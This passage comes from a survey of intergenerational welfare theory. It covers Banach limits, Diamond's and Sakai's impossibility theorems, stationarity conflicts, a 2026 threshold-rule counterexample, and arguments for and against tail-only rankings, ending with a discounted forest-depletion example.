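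The bounds leave the value of the doubling stream open, but every value except ½ depends on the length of a period. If we record the same history in periods half as long, every term appears twice, giving 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and then eight ones. The resulting stream is the mirror image v without its first term, so its value is 1 − W(u). A rule that gives the history 0.6 when a period is a century therefore gives it 0.4 when a period is fifty years.

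### Other derivations of the average

Lauwers had characterised the same class of linear functions in work published in 1995 and 1998. According to Nakamura, Lauwers assumed linearity, a Pareto axiom and a stronger form of anonymity. Under this form of anonymity, moving each generation t to date π(t) does not change a stream's value if π(t)/t approaches one, so that each move becomes negligible relative to the date. The axiom allows swapping neighbours all along the alternating stream. It also allows mixing each block of ones in the lengthening stream with the zeros that follow it, because the blocks near date t are only about √(2t) periods long. It does not apply to mixing neighbouring blocks in the doubling stream, which would move some generations to almost twice their original date. Nakamura's anonymity axiom covers only finite rearrangements, but his characterisation also needs mean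 consistency.

Marinacci characterised similar preferences over streams of lotteries in 1998. Pivato's *A characterization of Cesàro average utility* (2022) and Li and Wakker's *A simple and general axiomatization of average utility maximization for infinite streams* (2024) start from streams of outcomes that need not be numbers. Both use forms of separability, the principle that generations who fare equally well in two streams should not affect how those streams are ranked.

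Li and Wakker impose separability on repeating streams, anonymity within each cycle, and an Archimedean condition, by which enough repetitions of an advantage outweigh any fixed disadvantage. They do not need continuity, because joining the cycles of two repeating streams in suitable proportions produces a stream halfway between them, and repeating this step gives values as close together as one likes. They acknowledge the consequence for early generations, writing that "Only the long run matters."

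They also exclude streams like the doubling stream from their domain. Suppose one repeating stream has an average of 0.6 and another has an average of 0.4. A candidate stream is allowed only if repeating its first n terms forever gives a stream that is either no better than the 0.6 stream for all large n, or no worse than the 0.4 stream for all large n. The doubling stream fails this test because its running average keeps rising above 0.6 and falling below 0.4.

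### Why nobody can write down a linear extension

Nakamura proves that linear extensions exist using the Hahn–Banach theorem, which extends a linear function to a larger space without giving a formula. The proof depends on the Axiom of Choice, which states that for any family of nonempty sets there is a function that picks one element from each, even if nobody can state a rule for picking. Nakamura leaves open whether the axiom is necessary, but a theorem Lauwers proved in 2010 implies that it is.

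The theorem concerns measures, which give sizes to sets of dates. A Banach limit defines a measure if we let the size of a set be the value of the stream with 1 at the dates in the set and 0 elsewhere. Linearity makes this measure finitely additive, meaning that the size of two disjoint sets together is the sum of their sizes. A countably additive measure has the same property for infinitely many disjoint sets. The measure from a Banach limit is not countably additive, because each single date has size 0 but all dates together have size 1. It is also purely finitely additive, meaning that no countably additive measure except zero lies below it.

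Lauwers shows that any such measure yields a non-Ramsey set. This is a collection of infinite sets of numbers such that every infinite set in the collection has an infinite subset outside it, and every infinite set outside has an infinite subset in it. To decide whether an infinite set A belongs, Lauwers lists its members in order as n₀, n₁, n₂ and so on, then colours the dates from n₀ up to n₁ black, those from n₁ up to n₂ white, and so on alternately. A belongs if the black dates have a measure above ½. Removing n₀ from A swaps the colours on all but finitely many dates, which have measure zero. If the black dates measured more than ½, they now measure less, and vice versa, so only one of A and the smaller set belongs. If they measured exactly ½, Lauwers uses two other infinite subsets of A. The black dates of each include all the original black dates, and between them they also cover the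 white ones. One of the two therefore has black dates of measure at least ¾, so it belongs to the collection although A does not.

Adrian Mathias showed in 1977 that the usual axioms of set theory without Choice do not imply that a non-Ramsey set exists, even with dependent choice added. Dependent choice is a weaker axiom that permits an endless series of choices, each depending on the last, and constructive mathematicians generally accept it. Nobody can therefore define a linear extension of the average and prove from these axioms that the definition works. The extension is called a non-constructible object in this sense.

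An object may be constructible even if a proof that it exists is non-constructive. In his survey, Lauwers gives the example of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, whose well-known proof shows that a fixed point exists without locating it. Mathematicians later found algorithms for locating the point. Lauwers's own theorem rules out a similar improvement for Banach limits.

### Can such a rule guide policy?

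Lauwers objects that ranking policies is a normative question, and that only well-defined, constructible criteria can contribute to the debate. He applies this objection to the measures in Chichilnisky's criterion and to complete rankings that combine finite anonymity with sensitivity to gains. He and William Zame proved that such rankings are non-constructible. Suppose one adviser's linear rule gives the doubling stream 0.45 and another's gives it 0.55. The advisers disagree about whether the stream is better than a constant ½, and neither can define their rule explicitly enough for the other to check the number.

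The same difficulty arises in probability theory. Lauwers (2009), in *The uniform distributions puzzle*, discusses a problem that the statisticians Joseph Kadane and Anthony O'Hagan posed in 1995. In it, a computer scientist asks for the probability that a random integer has some property when all integers are equally likely. Such a finitely additive probability exists if we accept the Axiom of Choice, but no one can implement it. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* uses a related result about computability to argue that agents with limited powers cannot have degrees of belief that are merely finitely additive.

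The objection applies only to streams without a long-run average, because all of Nakamura's linear rules agree on the others. One reply is therefore to restrict the domain to streams that have an average, as Li and Wakker do. The doubling stream is hardly realistic, because with 25-year generations its twentieth block would last 13 million years. And if each generation's welfare were an independent draw from the same distribution, a long-run average would exist with probability one, by the law of large numbers. Still, futures without an average remain possible, and a planner who restricts the domain cannot rank them. Nakamura reports that Pivato and Fleurbaey (2024) regard the limited domain as a shortcoming.

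Lauwers also suggests the long-run floor, which is explicit and covers every stream. It gives the doubling stream 0, the same value as permanent misery. Dubey and colleagues construct an explicit rule that counts the generations below each fraction. It also ranks the two streams equally, because both have infinitely many generations below every fraction. The lower limit of the running average is a better choice for anyone who cares how often welfare is high, since it gives the doubling stream 1/3 and is just as explicit. Its drawback is that adding a common stream to two others can reverse their ranking.

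We can avoid both problems by accepting an incomplete ordering, in which u is at least as good as v exactly when the running average of u − v has a lower limit of at least zero. This partial ordering is explicit and fully additive, and it makes exactly the comparisons on which all of Nakamura's linear rules agree. It ranks the doubling stream above a constant 0.3 and below a constant 0.7, but does not compare it with a constant ½. A linear rule would rank those two, but the result would depend on an arbitrary choice of ultrafilter or something equivalent, so a planner loses little by leaving them unranked. Like the long-run average, this partial ordering gives early generations no weight.

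## How equal treatment and continuity exclude the early generations

Floors, ceilings and long-run averages ignore early generations because of how their formulas work. Theorems that economists have proved since the 1960s limit the prospects for another formula that treats generations equally without ignoring the early ones. Some show that a handful of axioms rule out everything except tail-only orderings. Others allow rules that respond to early generations, but only in special cases.

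### Diamond's theorem

In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond proved that no ordering of streams satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and sup-norm continuity together. An example shows why. Let the tail d list the welfare levels in finer and finer grids: first 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, then 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1, then 0.001, 0.002, ..., 1, and so on. The streams (1, d) and (0, d) differ only in the first generation's welfare, so strong Pareto ranks (1, d) higher.

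We can rearrange (1, d) by shifting the grid of hundredths one step. The first generation gets 0.01, the generation that had 0.01 gets 0.02, and so on up the grid, and the last generation in the grid gets the first generation's original 1. Only 101 generations move, so by finite anonymity the new stream is exactly as good as (1, d). Yet each generation's welfare in the new stream is within 0.01 of its welfare in (0, d). A grid of thousandths reduces the largest difference to 0.001, and finer grids bring it as close to zero as we like.

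If (1, d) were strictly better than (0, d), continuity would make it strictly better than every stream close enough to (0, d). But some of those streams are rearrangements of (1, d), so by equal treatment they are exactly as good as (1, d), which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out the opposite ranking, so the two streams must be equally good, and strong Pareto fails.

Deriving the tie does not require strong Pareto. Sakai (2003), in *Intergenerational preferences and sensitivity to the present*, generalised Diamond's theorem in this direction, proving that any binary relation with anonymity and sup-norm continuity is insensitive to changes in the welfare of the present generations. Early welfare can still matter for some tails. The infimum rule, for example, satisfies both axioms and ranks (½, ½, ½, ...) above (0, ½, ½, ...). But the two axioms exclude a guarantee that early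 welfare matters whatever the tail is, and with the tail d it never does.

Dropping continuity does not fully remove the conflict. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) recounts that Basu and Mitra showed in 2003 that no real-valued welfare function satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity if the set of welfare levels is rich enough. Svensson proved in 1980 that complete orderings with both properties exist, but they are non-constructible, like the linear extensions of the average.

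### From tail Pareto to the tail-only property

The tail d is contrived, and a planner might not care about a tie that occurs only with that tail. Sakai's later paper, *Limit representations of intergenerational equity*, gives conditions under which early generations make no difference, whatever the tail. It weakens strong Pareto to uniform Pareto, keeps finite anonymity and sup-norm continuity, and adds the axiom of weak non-substitution. Under this axiom, if the first generation loses and every later generation gains at least some fixed positive amount, the new stream must be at least as good as the old one, however large the loss and however small the gain.

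The first step of the proof derives what Sakai calls tail Pareto. This is tail-monotonicity stated as an axiom: a fixed gain to every generation from some date on makes a stream better, whatever happens earlier. Suppose that two generations at 0.9 precede an endless tail at 0.5. We can reduce both to almost nothing in exchange for a small gain to everyone else:

1. By weak non-substitution, (0, 0.91, 0.51, 0.51, ...) is at least as good as (0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, ...).
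2. By finite anonymity, we can swap the first two generations, which gives (0.91, 0, 0.51, 0.51, ...).
3. By weak non-substitution again, (0, 0.01, 0.52, 0.52, ...) is at least as good as that.
4. By uniform Pareto, (0.02, 0.02, 0.53, 0.53, ...) is strictly better still.

The proof has to move each early generation into the first position, because weak non-substitution applies only to that position. This takes one round per generation, so the proof divides the later generations' gain into one part for each round. The parts can be as small as necessary, because the axiom sets no minimum for the gain.

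Only the second step uses continuity. Suppose that (1, 0.5, 0.5, ...) were strictly better than (0, 0.5, 0.5, ...). By continuity, it would also be strictly better than (0, 0.5 + ε, 0.5 + ε, ...) for some small enough ε > 0. But tail Pareto ranks this last stream above (1, 0.5, 0.5, ...), because every generation after the first is better off by ε. The same argument with the original two streams swapped rules out the opposite ranking, so they tie. The argument works for any two streams that share a tail, so the ordering is tail-only.

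The four axioms also require streams that have a limit to be ranked by that limit. Uniform Pareto and continuity ensure that every stream is as good as one constant stream. Suppose that a stream has the limit 0.7 but is only as good as a constant 0.6. Its welfare eventually stays above 0.65, so tail Pareto ranks it above the constant 0.6, a contradiction. A constant above 0.7 leads to a similar contradiction, so the constant must equal the limit. The axioms do not determine how to rank streams without a limit, which is why both the long-run floor and the extensions of the long-run average satisfy them.

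Replacing finite anonymity with strong anonymity removes most of this remaining freedom, because the value of a stream can then depend only on its floor and ceiling. For example, the stream that repeats 0, ½, 1 for ever is exactly as good as the alternating stream (1, 0, 1, 0, ...). Raising every ½ to 1 gives a stream that is at least as good as the original, and lowering every ½ to 0 gives one that is at most as good. Both new streams contain only 0s and 1s, with infinitely many of each, so strong anonymity makes them exactly as good as the alternating stream. The original lies between them and so has the same value. The same argument works for any stream with finitely many welfare levels, once we disregard the levels that occur only finitely often. Continuity extends the result to all bounded streams.

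### How much weak non-substitution assumes

According to *Limit representations of intergenerational equity*, weak non-substitution is the weakest axiom of its kind in the literature. An earlier version by Lauwers requires the new stream to be strictly better, whereas Sakai allows a tie. Even the weak version comes close to ignoring the first generation. It requires that (0, 0.500001, 0.500001, ...) be at least as good as (1, 0.5, 0.5, ...), so a gain of one millionth to everyone later can justify taking everything from the first generation.

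One way to see what each axiom contributes is to drop it and look for a rule that satisfies the other three and still responds to early generations. This is possible for three of the four axioms:

| Rule | Axiom it violates | Early change that affects the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum that starts with generation 2 | Finite anonymity | Any change to generation 2 |
| Infimum | Weak non-substitution | Lowering generation 1 from ½ to 0 when all others have ½ |
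| Long-run floor, with ties broken by the infimum | Sup-norm continuity | The same |

The discounted sum in the first row ignores generation 1, as weak non-substitution and continuity require, but gives positive weight to every other generation. Finite anonymity, which was supposed to protect generations from arbitrary treatment, requires the ranking to treat them all equally, so if generation 1 has no weight, each of the others must have none either.

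Defenders of weak non-substitution can point out that the first generation's loss is finite, while a fixed gain to each of infinitely many generations has no finite total. The catching-up criterion gives the same ranking because the running total of gains eventually makes up for any initial loss. The axiom is hard to reject for anyone who adds up welfare without discounting, but much less attractive to those who object to letting gains add up without limit across people. That objection is the starting point for the complaint about sacrificing early generations.

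The infimum rule shows that the other axioms don't imply this one, but the rule is hard to defend as a whole. It ranks (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, ...) above (0.499, 1, 1, 1, ...), so a tiny loss to one generation outweighs a much larger gain to every other generation. It also ranks (1, 0.5, 0.5, ...) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, ...) as equal, because both have an infimum of 0.5.

Rank-discounted utilitarianism, which Zuber and Asheim proposed in 2012, is a more moderate way of rejecting weak non-substitution. In effect, it gives the most weight to the worst-off generation, the next most to the second worst-off, and so on. Formally, it takes the lowest discounted value that any rearrangement of the stream can have. Suppose that everyone has ½ and the first generation then falls to 0. With a discount factor of 0.9 and untransformed welfare levels, the new stream is at least as good as the original only if everyone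 else rises to about 0.556 or more. This rule satisfies uniform Pareto, finite anonymity and sup-norm continuity, so those three axioms are compatible with giving a badly-off early generation real but limited weight.

### Stationarity and the present

Other theorems reach a similar conclusion using stationarity instead of weak non-substitution. Stationarity requires that if two streams share the same first term, deleting it leaves their ranking unchanged. Koopmans used this condition in his 1960 axiomatic derivation of discounted utilitarianism. It is appealing for planning because, if each generation applies the same stationary rule to the stream ahead of it, no later generation will want to abandon a plan that was best at the start.

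The economist Tapan Mitra studied monotone orderings, which never rank a stream lower because some generations gain. He showed that if such an ordering satisfies finite anonymity and stationarity, and can be represented by a numerical function, it has "a certain lack of sensitivity" to the welfare of any finite number of generations. He called this "insensitivity to the present".

Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra (2020) state a sharper conflict in *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity*. They prove that no monotone welfare function satisfies stationarity and finite anonymity together with two further axioms, one requiring very little sensitivity to the present and the other very little continuity. The first, restricted dominance, requires only that (a, b, b, b, ...) be worse than (b, b, b, b, ...) whenever a is lower than b. The second, limited discontinuity, requires only that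 the value of constant streams change without jumps on some interval of welfare levels.

The proof takes only a few lines. Choose a and b from the interval without jumps, say 0.2 and 0.6. The value of (0.2, 0.6, 0.6, ...) lies between the values of the constant streams at 0.2 and 0.6, and since there are no jumps, it must equal the value of some constant stream in between. Suppose that this constant is 0.5. Writing ∼ for "equally good", we have:

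$$
\begin{aligned}
(0.2,\,0.6,\,0.6,\ldots)&\sim(0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5,\ldots) && \text{by the choice of the constant}\\
(0.5,\,0.2,\,0.6,\,0.6,\ldots)&\sim(0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5,\ldots) && \text{by stationarity}\\
(0.2,\,0.5,\,0.6,\,0.6,\ldots)&\sim(0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5,\ldots) && \text{by finite anonymity}
\end{aligned}
$$

The first and third lines imply that (0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, ...) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, ...) are equally good. If we delete the common first term, (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, ...) and (0.5, 0.6, 0.6, ...) are also equally good, which contradicts restricted dominance.

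Tail-only rules avoid the contradiction by giving up restricted dominance. One example, from Asheim and colleagues, is a weighted average of the long-run floor and ceiling, which satisfies all the other axioms. The infimum and rank-discounted utilitarianism satisfy restricted dominance but violate stationarity. For example, rank-discounted utilitarianism with a discount factor of ½ assigns 0.4 to a constant stream of 0.4 and 0.35 to (0.4, 0, 1, 1, ...), so the constant stream is better. Deleting the common first term leaves the constant stream's value at 0.4 but raises the other's to 0.5, which reverses the ranking. The second generation would therefore want to depart from the plan that the first generation chose.

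Stationarity can also favor the present. Asheim and colleagues prove that when it is combined with strong Pareto and sup-norm continuity instead of finite anonymity, it leads to a dictatorship of the present, at least when the streams being compared have limits. Each generation at 0.4 added to the front of a stream of endless 1s lowers the stream's value. The value cannot settle at that of a constant above 0.4, such as 0.45, because adding a generation at 0.4 in front of a constant 0.45 would lower it again. It therefore falls toward the value of a constant 0.4. Similarly, adding more and more generations at 0.5 in front of endless 0s raises the value toward that of a constant 0.5. So for some n, n periods at 0.4 followed by endless 1s (permanent bliss) rank below n periods at 0.5 followed by endless 0s (permanent misery).

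### A counterexample from 2026

Asheim and colleagues suspected that their theorem about finite anonymity did not need even limited continuity. They conjectured that stationarity, finite anonymity and restricted dominance were incompatible for any monotone welfare function, but they had neither a proof nor a counterexample. In October 2026 Dubey and colleagues refuted the conjecture with their threshold rule, which compares how many generations fall below ½, then below ⅓, and so on.

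The rule responds to early misfortune. It ranks a constant 0.6 above (0.2, 0.6, 0.6, ...) because no generation falls below ½ in the constant stream and one does in the other. But the rule ignores early gains above the level of the tail. In both (0.7, 0.6, 0.6, ...) and (0.9, 0.6, 0.6, ...), no generation falls below any threshold up to 0.6, and infinitely many fall below every higher threshold. The counts match at every threshold, so the streams tie even though the first generation is better off in the second.

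Dubey and colleagues prove that a gain to a single generation always counts if that generation was below the long-run floor of the improved stream. The first generation at 0.2 is below the floor of 0.6, whereas the one at 0.7 is above it. The threshold rule is monotone, numerical, stationary and finitely anonymous, so the "insensitivity to the present" in Mitra's result can't mean complete indifference to early generations.

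The rule is stationary because deleting a common first term lowers the same finite counts by one in both streams and leaves infinite counts infinite. The first line of the proof above fails for this rule because some streams have no constant stream that is exactly as good. For example, exactly one generation in (0.2, 0.6, 0.6, ...) is below ½, whereas the number of generations below a threshold in a constant stream is either zero or infinite.

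However, the rule repeats the jump between a constant ½ and a constant just below it at every fraction between 0 and 1, so every interval of welfare levels contains such jumps. The order of the list is also arbitrary, and it affects the ranking. With ½ first, a constant 0.55 beats (0.45, 0.9, 0.9, ...) because it has no generation below ½ and the other stream has one. With ⅔ first, the second stream wins because it has one generation below ⅔ and the constant stream has infinitely many. The rule proves that the axioms are compatible, but a planner would need a reason to consult ½ before ⅔, which the construction doesn't provide.

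### Whether continuity is a value judgement

The threshold rule escapes the impossibility by giving up continuity, so the case against it depends partly on why continuity should matter. Nakamura gives the usual defence, that an evaluation should be robust to small changes in each generation's welfare. Estimates of welfare are never exact, so a planner can hardly rely on a ranking that an error of one millionth could reverse.

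With infinitely many generations, however, "small" has no neutral meaning. Svensson wrote in 1980 that continuity here "also reflects a value judgement". Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo (2026), in *Future-blindness and the product topology*, quote this remark and illustrate it with streams that have a single 1 at date n and 0 everywhere else. By the sup norm, such a stream is at distance 1 from (0, 0, 0, ...), however late the 1 comes. The product topology, another notion of closeness, treats a sequence of streams as approaching a given stream if each generation's welfare, taken separately, approaches its level in that stream. As n grows, the single 1 moves past every fixed date, so by this standard the streams approach (0, 0, 0, ...).

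Continuity in the product topology leads to neglect of the distant future. Andrade and colleagues call an ordering eventually blind if improvements that start late enough can never reverse a strict preference, even if the improvements get larger the later they start. They prove that the product topology is the finest topology, within a standard class, for which every continuous ordering is eventually blind. Economists still have a practical reason to use this topology, because it guarantees that a continuous ordering has a best option in any budget set.

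Continuity in the product topology is enough by itself to make an ordering neglect the distant future, but sup-norm continuity leads to neglect of early generations only in combination with other axioms. Andrade and colleagues acknowledge that sup-norm continuity is not enough by itself, because discounted utilitarianism satisfies it and still gives weight to early generations.

A supporter of equal treatment cannot switch to the product topology either. Suppose we move the 1s among the first 2n terms of the alternating stream (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) to the front. Finite anonymity makes each rearranged stream exactly as good as the original. As n grows, the initial run of 1s lengthens, so the rearranged streams approach (1, 1, 1, ...) in the product topology. By continuity, the original is then exactly as good as (1, 1, 1, ...). Moving the 0s to the front instead makes it exactly as good as (0,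 0, 0, ...). The two constant streams would therefore be equally good, which violates uniform Pareto.

A supporter of equal treatment could instead choose a stricter standard of closeness than the sup norm, which would make continuity easier to satisfy. For example, the distance between two streams could be the sum of the differences in welfare over all generations. Raising everyone from 0.5 to 0.500001 would then be an infinitely large change, and continuity would not restrict how the ranking responds to it. Sakai's second step would fail, because it treats this kind of change as small. The choice of standard therefore depends on whether a change that is negligible for each generation is also negligible for all of them together. Someone who thinks that tiny gains to infinitely many generations outweigh any loss to the first already believes that such gains are not negligible together, so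 it would be odd for them to defend sup-norm continuity, which treats them as negligible.

Continuity also restricts orderings only if welfare can vary by arbitrarily small amounts. Suppose welfare has just eleven levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Welfare then cannot change by less than 0.1, so every ordering satisfies sup-norm continuity and Diamond's impossibility result no longer applies. Sakai's derivation of tail Pareto also fails, because a gain of 0.1 cannot be divided among a million early generations.

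The welfare scale matters even without continuity. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, consider an axiom that ranks a stream higher if no generation is worse off and all but finitely many are better off. They prove that a numerical rule can satisfy both this axiom and finite anonymity exactly when the scale contains no set of levels ordered like the integers ..., −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, .... The interval from 0 to 1 contains such a set, and on any scale that does, every ordering that satisfies both axioms is non-constructive. The whole numbers 1, 2, 3, ... do not contain one. For that scale, they construct a rule that prefers the stream with fewer generations at level 1, breaks ties by preferring fewer at level 2, and so on until some level occurs infinitely often. It ranks (1, 3, 3, ...) below (3, 3, 3, ...), but ranks (5, 3, 3,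 ...) equal to (3, 3, 3, ...), so it too ignores early gains above the level of the tail.

On a continuous scale, giving up continuity alone gives early generations little more weight. Tail Pareto follows from uniform Pareto, finite anonymity and weak non-substitution, so anyone who keeps those three axioms must still let any fixed gain in the tail outweigh everything before it. For example, the rule that ranks by the long-run floor and breaks ties by the infimum ranks a million generations at 0 followed by 0.500001 for ever above a million generations at 1 followed by 0.5 for ever. Early welfare affects this rule's ranking only when the floors are exactly equal, which we could hardly establish by estimating the distant future. To let early welfare compete with later gains, one has to reject weak non-substitution or finite anonymity.

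## Arguments for judging by the long run alone

Some economists who accept the axioms behind tail-only orderings argue that it is correct to neglect early generations, while others use these orderings for limited purposes where the neglect may do no harm. The arguments support claims of different strength. The stronger claim is that a tail-only ordering captures the whole of intergenerational value, so that two futures with the same tail are equally good. The weaker claim is only that it measures long-run value. Such an ordering ranks (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) and (0, 0, 0, 0, ...) as tied. Under the weaker claim, the tie means that both futures are equally bad in the long run, which is plainly true. Under the stronger claim, it means that nothing of value is lost if the first generation gets 0 instead of 1.

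### A vanishing share of the population

The most direct argument for judging by the long run alone is that any finite group makes up a vanishing share of an infinite population. Khan and Stinchcombe (2023), in *Intergenerational equity and sustainability*, model the infinite future as the limit of larger and larger finite populations in which every generation has the same weight. They call a group of generations null if its share of the first T generations goes to zero as T grows, and substantial if its share stays above some positive level. Any finite group is therefore null, even the first trillion generations.

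Economists have used models of this kind since the 1960s, and by convention they do not count a gain to a null group as a Pareto improvement. Under that convention, the tie between (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) and (0, 0, 0, 0, ...) violates no Pareto principle that applies to the model. In *Planning for the long run*, Khan and Stinchcombe (2018) accordingly say that their welfare functions treat present and future people equally and respect the Pareto criterion "modulo null sets".

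In Khan and Stinchcombe's model, a stream in which welfare always lies between 4 and 7 still ties with the original after any finite number of generations is added at the start, whether those generations are all at 0 or all at 9. The two altered streams also tie with each other. Khan and Stinchcombe grant that one can be "very uncomfortable" with this result, especially as a member of one of those first generations, and describe it as a drawback of their model.

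However, people's welfare can still matter when their share of the population approaches zero. Suppose that one person in a population of N gains one unit of welfare and nobody loses. Average welfare rises by 1/N, which is tiny if N is 10¹⁷. The outcome is still better for every finite N, even though the increase in the average approaches zero as N grows. Khan and Stinchcombe want infinite models to be interpretable as limits of large finite ones. By that standard, the gain should still count in the infinite case, because it breaks the tie between the two outcomes in every finite model.

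A claim is easier to outweigh when it belongs to a small share of the generations. If one generation in a million loses 0.5 and each of the others gains 0.01, the gains add up to about 20,000 times the loss. But an outweighed claim still has some weight, and when the first generation gains and nobody loses, there is no opposing claim.

The argument from shares also supports the long-run average better than the long-run floor. In the squares stream, the generations at 0 are a null group, but they alone keep the floor at 0, so a defender of the floor has to give weight to a group whose share of the generations tends to zero.

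### The end point of patience

Another argument for the long-run average starts from discounting. An economist who discounts but shares Ramsey's unease about it can keep lowering the discount rate, and Nakamura interprets the long-run average as the limit of this process. If a rate of 0.1 per cent is fairer than 1 per cent, and 0.01 per cent is fairer still, the average looks like the fairest rule.

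Discounting can remain unfair even as the discount rate goes to zero. With a discount factor δ of 0.99 and a horizon of 2,000 generations, the first thousand have 99.996 per cent of the total weight. Khan and Stinchcombe consider the case where δ approaches one while the horizon grows faster than 1/(1 − δ). The first half's share of the weight then approaches 100 per cent, so a benefit to everyone in the second half counts for almost nothing compared with the same benefit to everyone in the first. They conclude that Ramsey's complaint applies even to this limiting case.

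The example is consistent with Nakamura's result, which holds a single stream fixed as δ rises, whereas the example moves the halfway point further into the future. The weights of any two given generations therefore approach equality, but the weights of the two halves of history need not. Khan and Stinchcombe respond by requiring equal weights from the start, so their case for averaging depends on equal treatment and not on the vanishing discount rate.

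Taking the limit also loses some rankings that hold for every discount factor δ below one. However close δ is to one, discounting ranks the stream with extra generations at 9 above the original, and the original above the stream with extra generations at 0, but the long-run average ties all three. Jonsson and Voorneveld's criterion, which takes the limit of the difference between two discounted sums, keeps the rankings that hold for every δ, so a supporter of patience could just as well choose it.

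Khan and Stinchcombe object that the criterion is hard to use when outcomes are random. Suppose that in each of two streams, a separate coin toss gives every generation either 0 or 1. The difference between the running totals is a random walk that swings ever further in both directions, and the difference between the discounted sums does the same as δ approaches one. With probability one, the criterion leaves the two streams unranked, whereas the average gives each of them ½. This practical advantage of the average comes from completeness, not patience. Both rules rank the delayed stream above a constant 0.9.

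### The price of a complete ranking

A more pragmatic defence relies mainly on completeness. Because of Diamond's theorem, anyone who wants an ordering that is complete, continuous and impartial has to weaken strong Pareto. A 2024 survey by Pivato and Fleurbaey, *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*, lists long-run and averaging criteria among the responses to such conflicts, along with overtaking criteria. Nakamura argues that overtaking criteria keep strong Pareto only by giving up completeness or continuity, and that these properties are normatively appealing and possibly essential in economic applications, "not merely technical". Weakening Pareto "slightly", to uniform Pareto, seems preferable.

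Sakai's *Limit representations of intergenerational equity* concludes that an ethical ranking can reflect long-run movements but that "it is impossible to respect finite generations". Sakai concedes that tail Pareto, which lets a fixed gain in the tail outweigh anything that happens earlier, "might be controversial", but defends it on the grounds that it follows from axioms that seem less controversial.

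Whether the concession is slight depends on what replaces strong Pareto. Uniform Pareto allows a ranking to count gains that stop at some date, but doesn't require it to. Rank-discounted utilitarianism shows that wanting a complete, continuous and impartial ordering is not a sufficient reason to ignore the early generations.

In Nakamura's case, the missing step is one-generation additivity, which together with finite anonymity lets us transfer welfare between generations without making a stream better or worse. The stream (1, ½, ½, ...) gives the first generation ½ more than the constant stream (½, ½, ½, ...) does. We can take that extra ½ and give 0.001 to each of the next 500 generations. The new stream is as good as (1, ½, ½, ...), yet at every date it is within 0.001 of the constant ½. Spreading the ½ over more generations makes the difference as small as we like, so by continuity the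 original two streams are equally good. The same method works for any other change to finitely many generations, and it uses no Pareto axiom.

A utilitarian who cares only about totals will accept the transfers, but an egalitarian has reason to refuse them, because accepting them means treating a transfer from a generation at 0.2 to one at 0.9 as harmless. The egalitarian can avoid the argument by letting a generation's weight depend on how others fare, as rank-discounted utilitarianism does, although the resulting rule violates stationarity. Rescaling welfare so that gains to the worse off count for more is not enough, because the same argument applies to the rescaled numbers if the planner adds them up. The argument is therefore strongest for someone who already accepts that gains add up in the same way whoever receives them.

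The completeness of a tail-only ordering also doesn't help a planner choose between two streams with the same tail. The ordering declares them tied, which is no more help than a partial ordering that leaves them unranked.

### Steady states and side conditions

These ties would matter less if the ordering were used only for a narrower purpose, such as comparing steady states. Sakai first circulated parts of *Limit representations of intergenerational equity* under the title "A welfare economics foundation for steady state analysis". A steady state is the condition an economic model eventually settles into, and economists often compare policies by the level of consumption in the steady states they lead to. Ranking streams by their limits amounts to the same comparison.

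Ignoring the early generations is reasonable when the question is which steady state is better to live in, rather than whether to move from one to the other. Suppose that one policy settles at 0.8 after a hundred generations at 0.1, while another gives everyone 0.7 from the start. Comparing the steady states favours the first policy but leaves out the hundred generations at 0.1, which a planner would have to weigh before adopting it.

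Operations researchers face a similar issue when they maximise a system's long-run average performance. Khan and Stinchcombe explain that these researchers call the criterion underselective, because an optimal plan remains optimal however well or badly its first F periods go. This matters little for a factory that will run for decades, since the owner who bears the cost of a slow first week also receives the later profits, whereas early generations do not receive the later benefits.

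One remedy is to add a second criterion. In *On the foundations of intertemporal choice*, Ferejohn and Page (1978) showed that discounting fails a test of fairness "in a surprisingly strong fashion". They thought it pointless to search for a fair discount rate, and suggested that principles of equity might instead serve as side conditions, ruling out "gross inequities" before discounting is used to choose. Lauwers builds on this idea by proposing a strongly anonymous rule, such as the infimum or the long-run floor, for the first step. Such rules produce many ties, so a second step can then choose among the streams ranked highest in the first.

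How much early welfare matters depends on whether the first step maximises the long-run floor or only sets a minimum for it. If the planner maximises the floor and then uses discounting to choose among the streams that tie, early welfare only breaks ties. A stream that eventually settles at 0.9001 beats a constant 0.9, whatever happens early on. If the floor only has to reach a minimum such as 0.2, the planner uses discounting to choose among all the streams that pass, so early welfare can affect the choice even when their long-run floors differ.

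However, a minimum for the long-run floor is a poor safeguard against gross inequities because it sets no deadline for reaching that minimum. Consider a stream with a hundred generations at 1, then 10,000 generations at 0, and 0.25 for ever after. Its long-run floor is 0.25, so it passes. With δ at 0.99, its discounted value is about 0.63, so discounting ranks it above a constant 0.25. Applying the same minimum to the infimum, which is 0, would exclude this stream. A side condition of this kind works better when it covers every generation than when it covers only the tail.

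### Forests, species and other lasting goods

Some goods seem to matter partly because they last. In the late 1600s Vauban, Louis XIV's defence minister, observed that the French systematically over-exploited their forests, which need almost a hundred years after replanting to become productive. *Patient Preferences, Intergenerational Equity and the Precautionary Principle* (Khan and Stinchcombe 2014) cites this as an early argument for long-term social planning. People who want to preserve a forest, a species or a stable climate rarely have an end date in mind, and a plan to keep the forest for a thousand years and then destroy it would not satisfy them.

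Discounting can recommend exactly such a plan, as in Lauwers's forest example, and greater patience does not help. If we write x for δⁿ, the discounted value of the destructive plan (n generations at 0.1, the next n at 1, then 0 for ever) is

$$0.1\,(1-x)+x\,(1-x)=0.1+0.9x-x^2 .$$

This is highest at x = 0.45, where it equals 0.3025, against 0.25 for sustainable cutting, and neither figure depends on the discount factor. A more patient planner simply chooses a larger n to bring δⁿ back to about 0.45:

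| Discount factor | Best n | Generations before the forest is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 79 | 158 |
| 0.999 | 798 | 1,596 |
| 0.9999 | about 7,985 | about 15,970 |

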